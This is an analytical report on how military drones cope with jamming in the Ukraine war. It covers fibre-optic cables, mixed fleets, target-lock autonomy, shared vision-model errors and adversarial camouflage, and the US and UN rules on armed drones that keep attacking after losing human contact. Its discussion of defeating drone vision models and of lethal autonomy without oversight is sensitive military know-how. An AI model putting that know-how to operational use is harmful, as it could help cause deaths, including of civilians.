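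A longer cable also needs a heavier spool, which leaves less weight for explosives and makes the drone less agile. In the woods of Russia's Kursk region, pilots had to fly slowly so the cable would not catch on trees, and Ukrainian soldiers shot many of the drones down with shotguns. Ukrainian troops have also used motor-driven barbed wire to snap cables lying on the ground. No reliable public figure exists for how many cable-guided drones either army loses.

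Cables may be safer than radio links for a group of drones, even if cables fail more often, because each drone has its own cable. Suppose jamming stops all the radio drones on 30% of missions and none on the others, while each cable has a 40% chance of breaking, independently of the rest.

| Ten drones | Average number that arrive | Chance that none arrive | Chance that at least five arrive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
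| All on radio | 7 | 30% | 70% |
| All on cable | 6 | 0.01% | 83% |
| Five of each | 6.5 | 0.3% | 72% |

The drones on cable do worse on average but almost never fail completely. A commander who needs at least five to arrive should choose cable for all ten, and would gain little by mixing the two types equally. But if the route crosses a forest that could snag most of the cables together, the failures would no longer be independent, and using five radio drones would help protect against losing most of the swarm.

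Cable-guided drones also share a supply of fibre. The price of a kilometre of standard fibre in China rose from 16 yuan ($2.33) in January 2025 to 40 yuan ($5.83) a year later, according to a Russian publication cited in Kyiv Post's *Price of Chinese Fiber-Optic Cable Doubles as Russia Doubles Down on Drones*. This raised the price of fibre for a 20 km spool from about $47 to $117, a large increase for a drone that may cost only a few hundred dollars. Demand from AI data centres probably contributed. Ukraine winds its own spools but imports all the fibre from China and the West, according to DroneXL (2026). A shortage could therefore affect hundreds of Ukrainian drone makers at once, even if their designs have nothing else in common.

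Ukraine has so far bought many more fibre-optic drones despite the prices. Its defence ministry said it had delivered 92% of the previous year's total in under four months, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front*. At that pace, annual deliveries would nearly triple. Some soldiers had still complained of shortages in January. Russian units near Kharkiv still flew mostly radio drones because they lacked trained operators for fibre-optic ones, according to a Ukrainian brigade cited by the Institute for the Study of War.

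### Mixing different vehicles

A fleet can also use different kinds of vehicle. Joshi, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms*, sort mixed swarms by whether their members differ in behaviour, in hardware or in where they operate, such as in the air or on water. They argue that if all the drones are identical, anything that disables one is likely to disable the rest. In a mixed swarm, a ground robot with a laser scanner may keep mapping when dust blocks the aircraft's cameras.

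Their best evidence comes from the Subterranean Challenge, an underground robot competition run by DARPA, the US military research agency. The winning team, CERBERUS, combined walking and flying robots and coped with dust, darkness and lost communications that defeated less varied teams. But winning also takes good software and a skilled team, so the win does not show how much the variety contributed.

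Joshi and colleagues' own small simulations are weaker evidence. In one, a swarm covered a map sooner when at least 30% of its drones were faster than the rest. In another, a drone mapped obstacles better with the help of a ground vehicle. Faster drones and an extra vehicle would probably help even if variety itself had no value. To isolate the effect of variety, a test would have to expose a varied fleet and a uniform fleet of equal cost to the same failure.

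The researchers propose scoring resilience by dividing the swarm's performance during each type of failure by its normal performance, then averaging the results. But one swarm can score higher than another while performing worse in every condition. For example, a uniform swarm that searches 100 square kilometres in clear weather and 60 in fog would score 0.6, while a mixed swarm that searches 70 in clear weather and 49 in fog would score 0.7. The score also counts rare and common failures equally. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no standard measure, which makes it hard to compare the gains that different studies report.

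Varied equipment also has drawbacks. Most planning software is built for identical drones, and each type of vehicle needs its own controller. Aircraft communicate by radio and submerged vehicles by sound, so a group with both needs a gateway to translate between them. If it has only one gateway, that gateway is a new single point of failure. Batteries also run down at different rates, which complicates scheduling.

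Varied equipment also makes lost drones harder to replace. A unit of ten identical drones needs two spares to cover any two losses. If the unit has two drones of each of five types, and only the same type can replace a lost drone, it needs two spares of each type, or ten in all. For missions where jamming is likely or quick replacement matters, Joshi and colleagues recommend identical hardware with varied behaviour. That makes replacement easy, but it leaves the same radio and receiver in every drone.

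Ukraine has tried variety on a large scale, with more than 500 companies making drones by 2025. Molloy writes that its industry is moving towards standard, modular designs to avoid an uncoordinated "zoo of drones". Modules could preserve some variety at lower cost. If every airframe accepts the same plug, a workshop can fit half of them with one radio and half with another, while crews learn one aircraft and stock one set of propellers. All the drones would then share the plug and the software behind it, so these parts would need the most testing.

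### Drones as one weapon among several

An army that relies mainly on drones has a similar problem, because bad weather, jamming or the loss of trained pilots can weaken many types of drone together. In a 2025 RUSI essay, *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'*, airpower specialist Justin Bronk warned Western armies against copying Ukraine's reliance on drones. He accepts that small drones cause most Russian losses, but they do so against troops slowed by minefields and forced to spread out by artillery and missiles. Without those other weapons, he argues, Russia would find the drones much easier to counter.

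That October, Watling wrote that Russia's problem became simpler as Ukraine used fewer kinds of weapons, because Russia could concentrate on nets, jammers and hunting for pilots. Nets that stop small drones do not stop shells, so an enemy facing both needs two kinds of protection.

Ukraine's more successful assault units prefer to attack in bad weather and under heavy jamming because these conditions hinder both sides' drones, while their own artillery can still hit positions it has ranged in beforehand. Two commanders told Watling that they lost 5–10% of their force in successful attacks that used these methods, compared with up to 50% in failed attacks that didn't. The comparison exaggerates the benefit because failed attacks usually bring heavier losses whatever the method, and Watling notes that the sample is small.

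Artillery also depends partly on drones. Drones supply 86% of the targeting data available to Ukrainian commanders, by Molloy's figures. When the drones cannot fly, the guns still work but have few new targets. Some laser-guided shells also need a drone to point the laser. To keep artillery useful without drones, an army needs other ways to find targets, such as microphones, radar and equipment that locates enemy radios.

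Bronk also thinks cheap drones can help other weapons succeed by drawing fire from air defences so that a missile gets through. "They are not a replacement for your high-end weapon systems", Bronk told Forces News in *Stop the over-reliance on drones to win future battles*. Bronk's argument that Ukraine was slowly losing ground in 2025 despite its millions of drones is less convincing, because Ukraine was also short of soldiers and shells and might have lost more ground with fewer drones.

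The main reply to both researchers is that Ukraine had little choice. Watling writes that political developments in Washington had interrupted military aid, so Ukraine invested in a weapon that worked and "was under its control". Bronk agrees about the cause, saying in RUSI's *Why Drones Can’t Replace Traditional Firepower* (2025) that the Ukrainians "had to go that way out of necessity". A wide range of donated weapons may be less varied than it seems, because one political decision can stop the ammunition for many of them. Drones from hundreds of domestic workshops did not have that weakness, although many needed Chinese parts.

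NATO countries can still decide how much to spend on shells, aircraft and drones before a war. Senior officers in Ukraine's drone regiments told Watling that they used first-person-view drones very inefficiently because they lacked other weapons, and could use them far better alongside a more varied arsenal.

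## Can drones that navigate and decide for themselves do without the link?

Jamming can block a spare link too, so many designers try to make drones need fewer signals. Onboard software then does part of the operator's work, which engineers call autonomy. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 paper by Kateryna Bondar, found that drones in Ukraine typically did not find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard calls what exists now "task-level autonomy".

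The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law plans to automate drones in five levels, which the Kyiv School of Economics lists as steering to a target that a person has chosen, bombing automatically, choosing targets, navigating, and full autonomy. By November 2025 the company had reached the first level. But a drone can have one of these abilities without the others. A cargo drone may navigate on its own and never choose a target. How much an ability helps a jammed drone depends on which signal it replaces.

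| Function | Signal it replaces | What it still needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Holding course | Steering orders along the route | A heading and a position |
| Finding position by camera | Satellite navigation | Recognisable ground and a stored map |
| Tracking a chosen target | Video and steering orders near the target | A link until the pilot has marked the target, then a clear view |
| Choosing targets | The video a person needs in order to choose | A permitted area and a model that recognises the right objects |
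| Coordinating with others | Orders that divide up the work | Messages between drones, or a view of the neighbours |

None of them protects a drone's circuits from a high-power radio weapon.

### Finding the way

By 2022, autopilots could take off, hold a course and height, follow a planned route and land. A drone with these abilities can cross a jammed area without orders, but only if it can determine its position. According to the Kyiv School of Economics, standard motion sensors can usually guide a drone home when satellite navigation fails, but they are not accurate enough to hit a target.

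Alternatives began to reach the front in 2023. Twist Robotics, a Ukrainian company, developed a module called Oscar that lets existing drones navigate by matching the ground to a stored map. Bavovna.ai improved the motion sensors' estimate by combining it with readings from a compass, a barometer and an airflow sensor. Some drones work out their position from radio beacons on the ground, but this replaces one radio signal with another and works only within line of sight.

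Camera navigation became practical once drones could carry enough computing power. RUSI recounts that in experiments at MIT in 2006, a computer on the ground had to feed data to the drones because they could not process it themselves. A compact Nvidia chip released in 2015 removed much of that limit, and the latest versions can process almost ten times as much data. Drones no longer need a link to the ground computer, but their manufacturers now depend on a supply of chips.

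Ground vehicles are further behind. Kostiuk and colleagues explain that fighting keeps changing the terrain, so training a model to cross it is slow and expensive. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground vehicles and first-person-view drones, and no infantry. But people steered all the machines remotely, CSIS notes, so attacking without infantry made Ukraine more dependent on radio links.

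### Keeping hold of a target after the video fails

For the last few hundred metres, where a drone is most likely to lose its link, Kostiuk and colleagues describe the usual remedy, a small computer and camera that sit alongside the drone's normal electronics. The process, known as target lock, works like this:

1. The pilot flies by video until the target is visible, then marks it on the screen.
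2. The added computer stores what the marked part of the picture looks like and takes over the steering.
3. In each new picture, it searches for the same object near the place where it last appeared.
4. It passes corrections to the autopilot to keep the drone heading for the object, and repeats this many times a second.

Once the computer has taken over, it steers using only the drone's own camera. If jamming then cuts the video link, the pilot's screen goes blank but the drone keeps correcting its course. At 25 metres per second, the drone takes 20 seconds to cover the last 500 metres. In that time, an uncorrected side wind of 5 metres per second could push it 100 metres off course, and a lorry travelling at 10 metres per second would move 200 metres. Target lock can correct for both as long as the lorry stays in the camera's view.

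Basic systems follow an area of contrast in the picture and need no training. They may lose the target if smoke covers it, or switch to a shadow beside it. More advanced systems use a trained model that recognises types of object, which helps them keep tracking a partly hidden vehicle.

The pilot has to mark the target before the video fails. CSIS reports that the range at which software can recognise a target has risen from about 300 m to an average of 1 km in combat, or 2 km in the best conditions. If jamming cuts the video 800 m from the target, a system that works at 300 m is still too far away to recognise it. One that works at 1 km gives the pilot 200 m, or eight seconds, to choose a target. But a jammer with four times the power cuts the video at twice the distance, 1.6 km, before the 1 km system can recognise anything.

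The Fourth Law's module, TFL-1, lets the operator intervene during the approach, but only while the link works.

### How much does it improve the hit rate?

In the best-known figures, CSIS reports that autonomous navigation, including the final approach, raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. A unit may then need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. CSIS also reports that strikes become three to four times as likely to succeed, which fits a starting rate of 20%, but from 10% the improvement would be seven- or eightfold.

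Bondar based the paper on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and US manufacturers. The manufacturers have an interest in reporting high figures, and Breaking Defense (2025) notes that Bondar is a former adviser to the government in Kyiv. Drones with and without the software may also have faced different jamming and attacked different kinds of targets, which interviews cannot control for. CSIS adds that precision is "not very high" and that forces may accept a strike within a reasonable radius, so a success may not be a direct hit.

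The size of the improvement also depends on how often ordinary drones hit. Watling and Reynolds put the hit rate of first-person-view drones at 20–40%, so a rate of 70–80% would be roughly two to four times as high.

Shield AI, a US company whose Hivemind software flies several kinds of aircraft and munitions, gives a more recent figure. Its president, Ryan Tseng, says in Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* (June 2026) that munitions using Hivemind hit their targets at least 75% of the time in real conflicts. That is close to CSIS's range, but it is a seller's figure for different weapons, so it does not confirm the Ukrainian figure.

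Hit rates also change as the enemy adapts. Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving*, from the same month, reports that one of Ukraine's main long-range drones may be recovering some of its effectiveness after a long and steep decline. The 70–80% figure from early 2025 may therefore now be too high or too low. A fair test would install the software on half of a batch of identical drones, assign missions to both halves at random and count the hits.

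Even a smaller improvement could be worth the money. If target lock doubled the price of a drone, it would have to double the hit rate to keep the cost per hit the same, and prices are falling. *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500* (Amir, 2026) describes the Vyriy 15, a Ukrainian drone in the $500 class that has AI guidance for the final approach and reportedly hit Russian supplies 110 km away. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* reports that by July 2026 Ukraine had approved another model with TFL-1, the Kolibri 10 Advance.

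### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 drones from lorries parked near Russian airbases and attacked strategic bombers there. RUSI calls the drones partially autonomous and says their open-source autopilot software, which hobbyists and companies had improved for nearly two decades, was critical to the attack. The drones also used machine vision.

The software supported the pilots but did not replace them. President Zelensky said the operation used as many operators as drones. According to the security service, drones that lost their signal continued along a planned route under software control. There is no public count of how many did so or how many of those hit an aircraft, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the operation's success came from autonomy.

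The conditions also suited the software. The parked aircraft were large and stationary, which made them easier to recognise than a camouflaged vehicle under trees. The lorries had brought the drones close to their targets, which left less distance for navigation errors to build up. Each drone had its own pilot, so the attack was closer to 117 separate flights with the same software than to a swarm, although RUSI describes it as "swarm-like".

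### Letting the drone choose

A drone that chooses its own target does not need a video link, even before the final approach. Most of the machine learning in use does narrower tasks than choosing targets. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) explains that models are easier to put on drones when they do a specific, predictable task that needs little processing power or memory. For example, Ukraine's Saker Scout can identify up to 64 types of military target and send their coordinates for others to strike, according to Kostiuk and colleagues.

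*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose and bombed a target in a NATO-backed project, relying on a map drawn by a person. The operator's decision still mattered, but it needed no link because it was made before the flight.

DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that a Russian Molniya drone chose its own target on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. If it did, jamming its video would not have saved them, and no one watching the video could have noticed the civilians and called off the attack.

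### Coordinating through jamming

Drones that navigate on their own may still need messages to divide up their work. Yang and colleagues describe software trained to keep drones communicating despite jamming. It repeatedly senses interference, chooses a response and acts on it. It can raise transmission power, change channel, hide the signal below the background noise, send decoy signals that attract the jammer, or pass messages around the affected area. The software learns which responses work by trying them against a simulated jammer.

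Joshi and colleagues report that policies trained this way had a 40% higher success rate than conventional methods. The figure, which they took from a 2023 paper by Lv, Xiao and colleagues, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based UAV Swarm Communications Against Jamming*, describes success against simulated attacks on communication. It does not show that 40% more missions succeed, because a swarm can keep its messages flowing and still fail to find its target. The wording also leaves open whether a success rate of 50% would become 70% or 90%.

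A real jammer is harder to counter than a simulated one. Yang and colleagues point out that the drones have little information about the enemy, who may also change tactics. A policy trained to avoid a jammer that sweeps steadily across the channels may do badly against one that listens before it jams. If every drone has the same policy, an enemy who works out how to predict it can exploit it across the whole swarm.

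Another approach is to reduce the number of messages drones need. Joshi and colleagues cite a method that trains robots to divide goals among themselves almost as a central planner would. When there was time for only a few rounds of messages, it did better than auctions, in which robots bid for tasks.

Some swarms don't use messages between drones. In 2023, Horyna, Baca and colleagues published a design for search-and-rescue drones that coordinate "without explicit communication". In such swarms, each drone watches its neighbours with its own sensors and follows rules such as keeping a certain distance and turning when they turn. A jammer has no inter-drone link to attack, but the drones must stay within sight of each other and can share only what their movements show. For example, when one drone turns, the others may be able to infer that something is ahead but not what it is.

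Reactions also take time to spread. If each drone in a line of ten needs 0.3 seconds to detect that the one in front has turned, the last drone turns 2.7 seconds after the first. At 20 metres per second, it has flown another 54 metres by then.

### Tests by the companies that sell the software

In July 2026 Shield AI and the defence company L3Harris flew a test in which drones avoided hostile transmitters. In *L3Harris and Shield AI complete first autonomous DiSCO EW drone flight*, Singsit (2026) calls it the first live flight trial of L3Harris's DiSCO system. RBC-Ukraine, citing L3Harris's press office, reports that one drone detected and analysed the transmitters and sent the information over a network. Hivemind then directed other drones around the danger without an operator.

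The two companies that ran the test also sell the products, so the result is evidence that the system can work but doesn't measure how often it does. The system also relied on a network to warn the other drones, and the warning may not get through if the transmitter is a jammer that has already cut off the first drone.

Hivemind also controlled the first formation flight by Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that the US Air Force is developing to fly with its fighters. Stassis (2026) reports in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that the jets also practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. Shield AI says the software helped Honeywell achieve autonomous flight in six weeks instead of 54, according to Terrill (2026) in *Shield AI software cuts autonomous flight development to six weeks*.

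This speed is the main attraction of a common software package, but the package may also give munitions, jets and smaller drones from different manufacturers the same faults.

### When every drone makes the same mistake

Autonomy can remove one single point of failure, the link, and introduce another, the shared model. Two drones with the same model will normally produce the same output from the same image, whether it is right or wrong. If the training images included no snow, or no vehicles under a new type of camouflage net, every drone using that model may make the same mistake when it encounters them. The same applies if ambulances were labelled as military lorries in the training data.

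Each drone sees a slightly different picture, so copies of the same model do not always fail together. Suppose a model misses 20% of vehicles. If the misses depend only on the angle and light each drone happens to have, ten drones will all miss a given vehicle about once in 10 million times. If they depend only on the vehicle's camouflage, all ten will miss one vehicle in five. A manufacturer testing one drone at a time would report the same 80% success rate in both cases.

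CSIS says AI software can see through decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but also that it has difficulty tracking camouflaged or fast-moving targets. Both can be true, because a model may recognise the decoys it was trained on and fail on new ones. CSIS says models need continuous updates with real battlefield data to stay accurate. Until an update arrives, every drone with the old model has the same weakness.

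An enemy who recovers a working model from a captured drone can look for that weakness by testing camouflage against the model in a workshop, then use whatever works against the rest of the fleet. DroneXL reports that the Nvidia computer in the Molniya was unencrypted. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software partly to make captured modules much harder to study.

Joshi and colleagues did not test their argument about identical drones on vision models, and the closest experiments come from related fields. In *FlyTrap* (2025), Xie and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, used an umbrella with a specially designed pattern to deceive drones that automatically follow people. The drones flew close enough to be caught or to crash. The attack worked on commercial drones from DJI and HoverAir. The researchers did not test a swarm, but the umbrella would probably deceive other drones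 with the same tracking software.

Different models can share errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. The 60% figure does not carry over to the models that interpret drone camera images, but the result is a reason not to assume that another manufacturer's model will fail on different images.

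Breaking Defense reports that Ukraine retrained publicly available AI models on its own combat data and put them on a variety of drones. Two companies may start from the same public model and train it on similar footage, so their drones could make the same errors.

Even so, autonomy may be a good choice. Suppose jamming stops a whole group of radio-controlled drones on 30% of missions, while a shared error in a vision model stops a whole group of autonomous drones on 5%. The autonomous group is much more likely to succeed, although it can still fail all at once. Its advantage shrinks if the enemy finds the error and triggers it with cheap nets or paint.

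### Varied models, other sensors and simple limits

One remedy is to use different detection models within the same group of drones. Suppose each model misses 10% of vehicles. If all ten drones carry the same model, they all miss the same 10%. If five carry a second model whose misses are independent of the first's, only 1% of vehicles escape both. But if the second model also misses half of the vehicles that the first misses, 5% escape. To reduce this overlap, the second model should have different training data as well as a different design.

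Releasing updates in stages is cheaper, but it does not protect against an error that the old and new versions of a model share.

Using several types of sensor can help when the camera image itself is misleading. A plywood decoy tank may look real on an ordinary camera but too cold on a heat camera. But a real tank that has stood still all night may also look cold, and the enemy can put a heater in the decoy. The software has to decide which sensor to rely on, and a mistake in that decision is again common to every drone running the same software.

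Extra sensors also add weight and cost, which is a problem for a $500 drone. Some drones in the swarm could instead carry ordinary cameras and others heat cameras. But the drones would then have to compare what they see, which requires the links that autonomy was meant to replace.

*Onboard checks* limit what the complicated software may do. A small, separate program can block an attack outside a permitted area, keep the drone above a minimum height, or send it home if it loses sight of the target for too long. The program doesn't need to recognise a tank, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly than a vision model. The map a person drew for the Swedish drone could serve as such a limit.

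Such a check is only as reliable as the information it uses. If false satellite signals shift a drone's reported position by 2 km, the boundary of the permitted area effectively shifts by the same distance. A check that relies on position therefore needs a position anchor too.

A rule can also be wrong for the situation. The L3Harris rule to keep 80 metres from other objects, for example, made a drone boat capsize the vessel towing it. Tests of a safety rule should therefore include towing, launching and repairs as well as the mission.

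A good check makes a shared error less harmful but does not complete the mission. If a model mistakes a row of buses for military lorries, a boundary around the town can stop all hundred drones from attacking the buses, but the drones will then return without having bombed the real lorries.

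## What can human oversight do when the link fails?

A person can correct or stop a drone in flight only through a link, and armed forces most want drones to act alone where that link is likely to fail. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes this as the expected use of lethal autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without manual control. To keep a person in charge under jamming, a force has to make the decision before the link fails or keep someone close enough to maintain a link that the enemy cannot easily break.

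### Limits set before launch

A commander can decide beforehand what a drone may do while out of contact by setting limits on area, time and target. US policy accepts this as human judgment. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a person can assess the situation and deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously, without manual control.

Suppose a commander allows armed drones to attack only tanks, inside a square 2 km wide, for the next ten minutes. False navigation signals can make the drones misplace the boundary, and a vision model may mistake a tractor for a tank. The time limit depends only on an onboard clock, which jamming cannot slow down. The limit also caps how far a drone can travel. At an airspeed of 25 metres per second, it flies at most 15 km through the air in ten minutes, even if its navigation is completely wrong.

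A short time limit also keeps the commander's decision up to date. Suppose that each minute there is a 1% chance of an event that would make a person call off the attack, such as civilians entering the area. The chance that this has happened is about 0.1% after eight seconds without contact, almost 10% after ten minutes and 45% after an hour. The true rate differs greatly between an empty field and a town, so a ten-minute limit may be cautious in the field but much too long in the town.

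### Stopping compared with carrying on

When an unarmed reconnaissance drone loses its link, carrying on is usually a better default than turning back. Suppose a drone is sent to photograph a bridge, and an enemy jammer beside the bridge blocks every drone's link within 5 km. If drones turn back when they lose contact, one jammer stops them from photographing about 79 square kilometres. If the drone carries on at 20 metres per second, it reaches the bridge about four minutes after losing contact, and the crew gets the pictures about four minutes after that, when the drone leaves the jammed area. The enemy may capture the drone and its pictures, but it can do little other harm unless it crashes into somebody.

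Now suppose ten armed drones have orders to attack fuel lorries at the same bridge. If they turn back, the lorries cross safely, and the enemy can do the same at every bridge where it has a jammer. If they carry on and a pilot has already marked the lorries, target-lock software can finish the attack within seconds. But drones that still have to find the lorries may come across a queue of civilian vehicles, with nobody able to call them off.

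| Mission | What the enemy gains if jammed drones stop | What the enemy gains if they carry on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance | A hidden area around each jammer | A few minutes' delay, and perhaps a captured drone |
| Armed, target already marked | The target escapes | Little, unless the target can hide or move out of view |
| Armed, drone chooses the target | The target escapes | A way to remove the human check and leave the software facing decoys |

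Designers can also avoid setting a single default for all of a drone's functions. In a commentary for the Modern War Institute, the independent researcher Burak Oktenli proposes that a drone should lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed. A jammed weapon might no longer be free to attack but could still navigate, follow a target, relay data or move to a safer position. One objection is that jamming would then protect the enemy. Oktenli replies that leaving a weapon's full authority in place doesn't defeat the jamming and "simply converts uncertainty into permission".

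Oktenli focuses more on how a drone regains its permissions. If one good position reading or a brief return of the link restores the right to attack, an enemy can influence when the drone may fire by switching a jammer on and off. Oktenli therefore wants a drone to lose permissions immediately and regain them slowly, after sustained good data, confirmation from an independent sensor or a fresh order. Similarly, a thermostat that turns the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C doesn't keep switching back and forth at 20°C.

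Slow recovery lets a jammer disable a drone with short bursts. If a drone needs 30 seconds of unbroken good data before it may attack, a one-second burst every 30 seconds would keep it from ever attacking. The jammer would transmit only about 3% of the time, which also makes it harder to find. Accepting an independent sensor as an alternative would help, provided the same burst does not disturb that sensor too. Oktenli gives no test results for the proposal but does say what testers should measure, including whether pulsed interference makes a weapon switch back and forth between having and not having permission to attack.

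### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually known as Directive 3000.09, included a rule for lost contact. It applied to semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. Those on uncrewed platforms had to be designed not to select and attack new targets "in the event of degraded or lost communications". They could still finish attacking a target that an operator had already selected, so the rule allowed target lock.

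The Department of Defense kept that sentence when it amended the directive in 2017, but dropped it from *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the old text that January.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not choose new targets | No separate rule |
| Limits on each engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
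| If the weapon cannot keep to them | End the engagement or seek operator input | End the engagement or obtain operator input |
| Supervised autonomous weapons that need no senior review | Those defending crewed bases and platforms | Also those defending uncrewed vehicles |

Dropping the sentence changes less in practice than it might seem. The 2023 definition still limits semi-autonomous weapons to targets an operator has selected. A drone designed to start choosing targets when it loses contact would therefore count as autonomous, and three senior officials would normally have to approve it before development and again before it enters service. The newer text is also stricter in some ways. It adds limits on area, and it changes "seek" an operator's input to "obtain" it, which a weapon with no link cannot do.

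Once those officials have approved an autonomous weapon, however, it does not have to stop just because it loses contact. It may continue as long as it can stay within the limits its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, and no operator can respond, it must end the engagement. The directive does not cover unarmed drones, so the reconnaissance drone at the bridge could continue under either version.

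Supervised weapons are a harder case. The directive defines them as autonomous weapons whose operator can step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, which is partly why some of them can skip the senior review. If jamming cuts off the operator, the weapon can still select and attack targets without supervision. The 2023 text has no rule for this situation beyond its general limits on time and area.

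The difference between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons may also be only a setting. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that policy alone keeps some weapons semi-autonomous when they are technically capable of full autonomy. An error in a configuration file could then change what a whole fleet does when it loses contact.

The 2023 text may no longer be in force. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the memorandum also requires a review every year. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking what would reduce the danger to US troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or restricted operators' ability to exercise judgment. The update was still pending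 in late July, according to Tan, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early-September deadline.

Congress could settle part of the question. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a bill that would make human judgment a legal requirement. The department could not remove that requirement by revising its directive, as it did with the sentence on lost communications. But if the law used "judgment" in the same sense as the directive, a commander could still exercise that judgment before launch.

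### The United Nations talks

The international negotiations show the same ambiguity. A group of government experts meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, to work on a common text about autonomous weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that delegations were still sharply divided when the year's first session ended on 6 March. Several states wanted binding language requiring "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life.

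Whether a jammed drone may attack depends largely on what "control" means. A commander can exercise judgment before launch, but if control means the ability to intervene during the flight, a drone that attacks without contact breaks the rule. States that want to permit such attacks could answer that limits on time and area are the control appropriate to that context. The group was preparing recommendations for a Review Conference in November 2026, but in March it had not agreed on a text that would settle the question.

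### Should an armed drone continue without contact?

Those who would let a jammed swarm continue can point out that armies already use weapons nobody can recall. An artillery shell doesn't turn back if a bus drives into its path, and a homing missile may lock on to its target only after launch. If drones alone must stop when jammed, an army may have to use less precise weapons instead, or send soldiers. The enemy could also stop the drones by turning on a jammer. Michael Horowitz (2025) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the US doesn't require a human in the loop, though people often say it does. The US directive requires senior leaders to approve some autonomous weapons.

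Opponents can reply that a shell lands soon after someone aims it, while a drone may search for half an hour and then select a target itself. The longer it searches, the less the original decision reflects what is on the ground. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. If a drone attacks the wrong vehicle an hour after launch, investigators may struggle to hold anyone responsible, because the commander set lawful limits, the operator had no link and the programmers never saw the target.

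A human check matters most when many drones share a vision model. If the model mistakes buses for military lorries, a person who notices the first mistake can stop the other drones. Jamming removes that check from the whole group at once. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that frontier AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei was referring to the largest general-purpose models. A small program trained to recognise tanks may be more predictable within its task but worse at detecting that a situation has changed.

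Suppose jamming cuts off 100 armed drones from their operators, and 60 would hit something if they carried on. If a person would have called off 3% of those strikes, carrying on produces about 58 justified strikes and 2 that should not have happened, while stopping produces neither. Many commanders would accept that result against tanks in open country. But an enemy who knows the drones will carry on can raise the 3% by parking its vehicles beside a hospital or putting decoys that look like tanks near a busy road.

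The two positions are closest when an operator has already picked the target and the drone needs only seconds to reach it. Continuing the attack is then easy to defend, and even the 2012 directive allowed it. They differ most over drones that search for new targets after losing contact. The case for letting these drones continue depends on short time limits and an area with few civilians. Data on how often operators call off attacks at the last moment would help, but armed forces rarely publish it.

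### Crews and recovery teams nearby

A crewed aircraft or vessel near the drones can keep a person in contact with them by shortening the link. If a crewed jet flies 5 km from a drone and the ground station is 50 km away, the jet's signal reaches the drone 100 times (20 dB) stronger than the ground station's, assuming equal transmitters. A jammer then needs 100 times the power to have the same effect. But if air defences force the jet to stay 40 km away, the gain shrinks to a factor of about 1.6 (2 dB). To get the larger gain, the crew has to accept some of the danger the drone was meant to spare them.

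In December 2025 Boeing and the Australian air force reported a test that used this arrangement. An uncrewed MQ-28 Ghost Bat shot down a target drone with a missile after an operator aboard a crewed E-7A radar aircraft authorised the shot. A crewed F/A-18F fighter supplied targeting data. The test shows that an operator in the air can supervise an uncrewed jet and make the final decision to fire. However, it was a planned shot at one target, and Boeing did not mention any jamming.

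In an earlier test, in December 2020, the US Air Force flew an XQ-58A Valkyrie drone with an F-22 and an F-35 over Arizona. The two fighters use incompatible data links, so the drone carried equipment to translate between them. That equipment lost its connection soon after take-off, and the team could not complete several of its objectives. No enemy was interfering and the aircraft were close together, but only the drone could translate between the links.

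Some other demonstrations provide only limited evidence for this kind of oversight. RUSI recounts that 100 small Perdix drones were launched from an F-18 fighter in 2016, but launching drones does not test whether anyone can supervise them afterwards. The formation flight by the US Air Force's uncrewed jets tested how they fly with each other, and a pilot who has to approve their attacks would need to learn a separate job.

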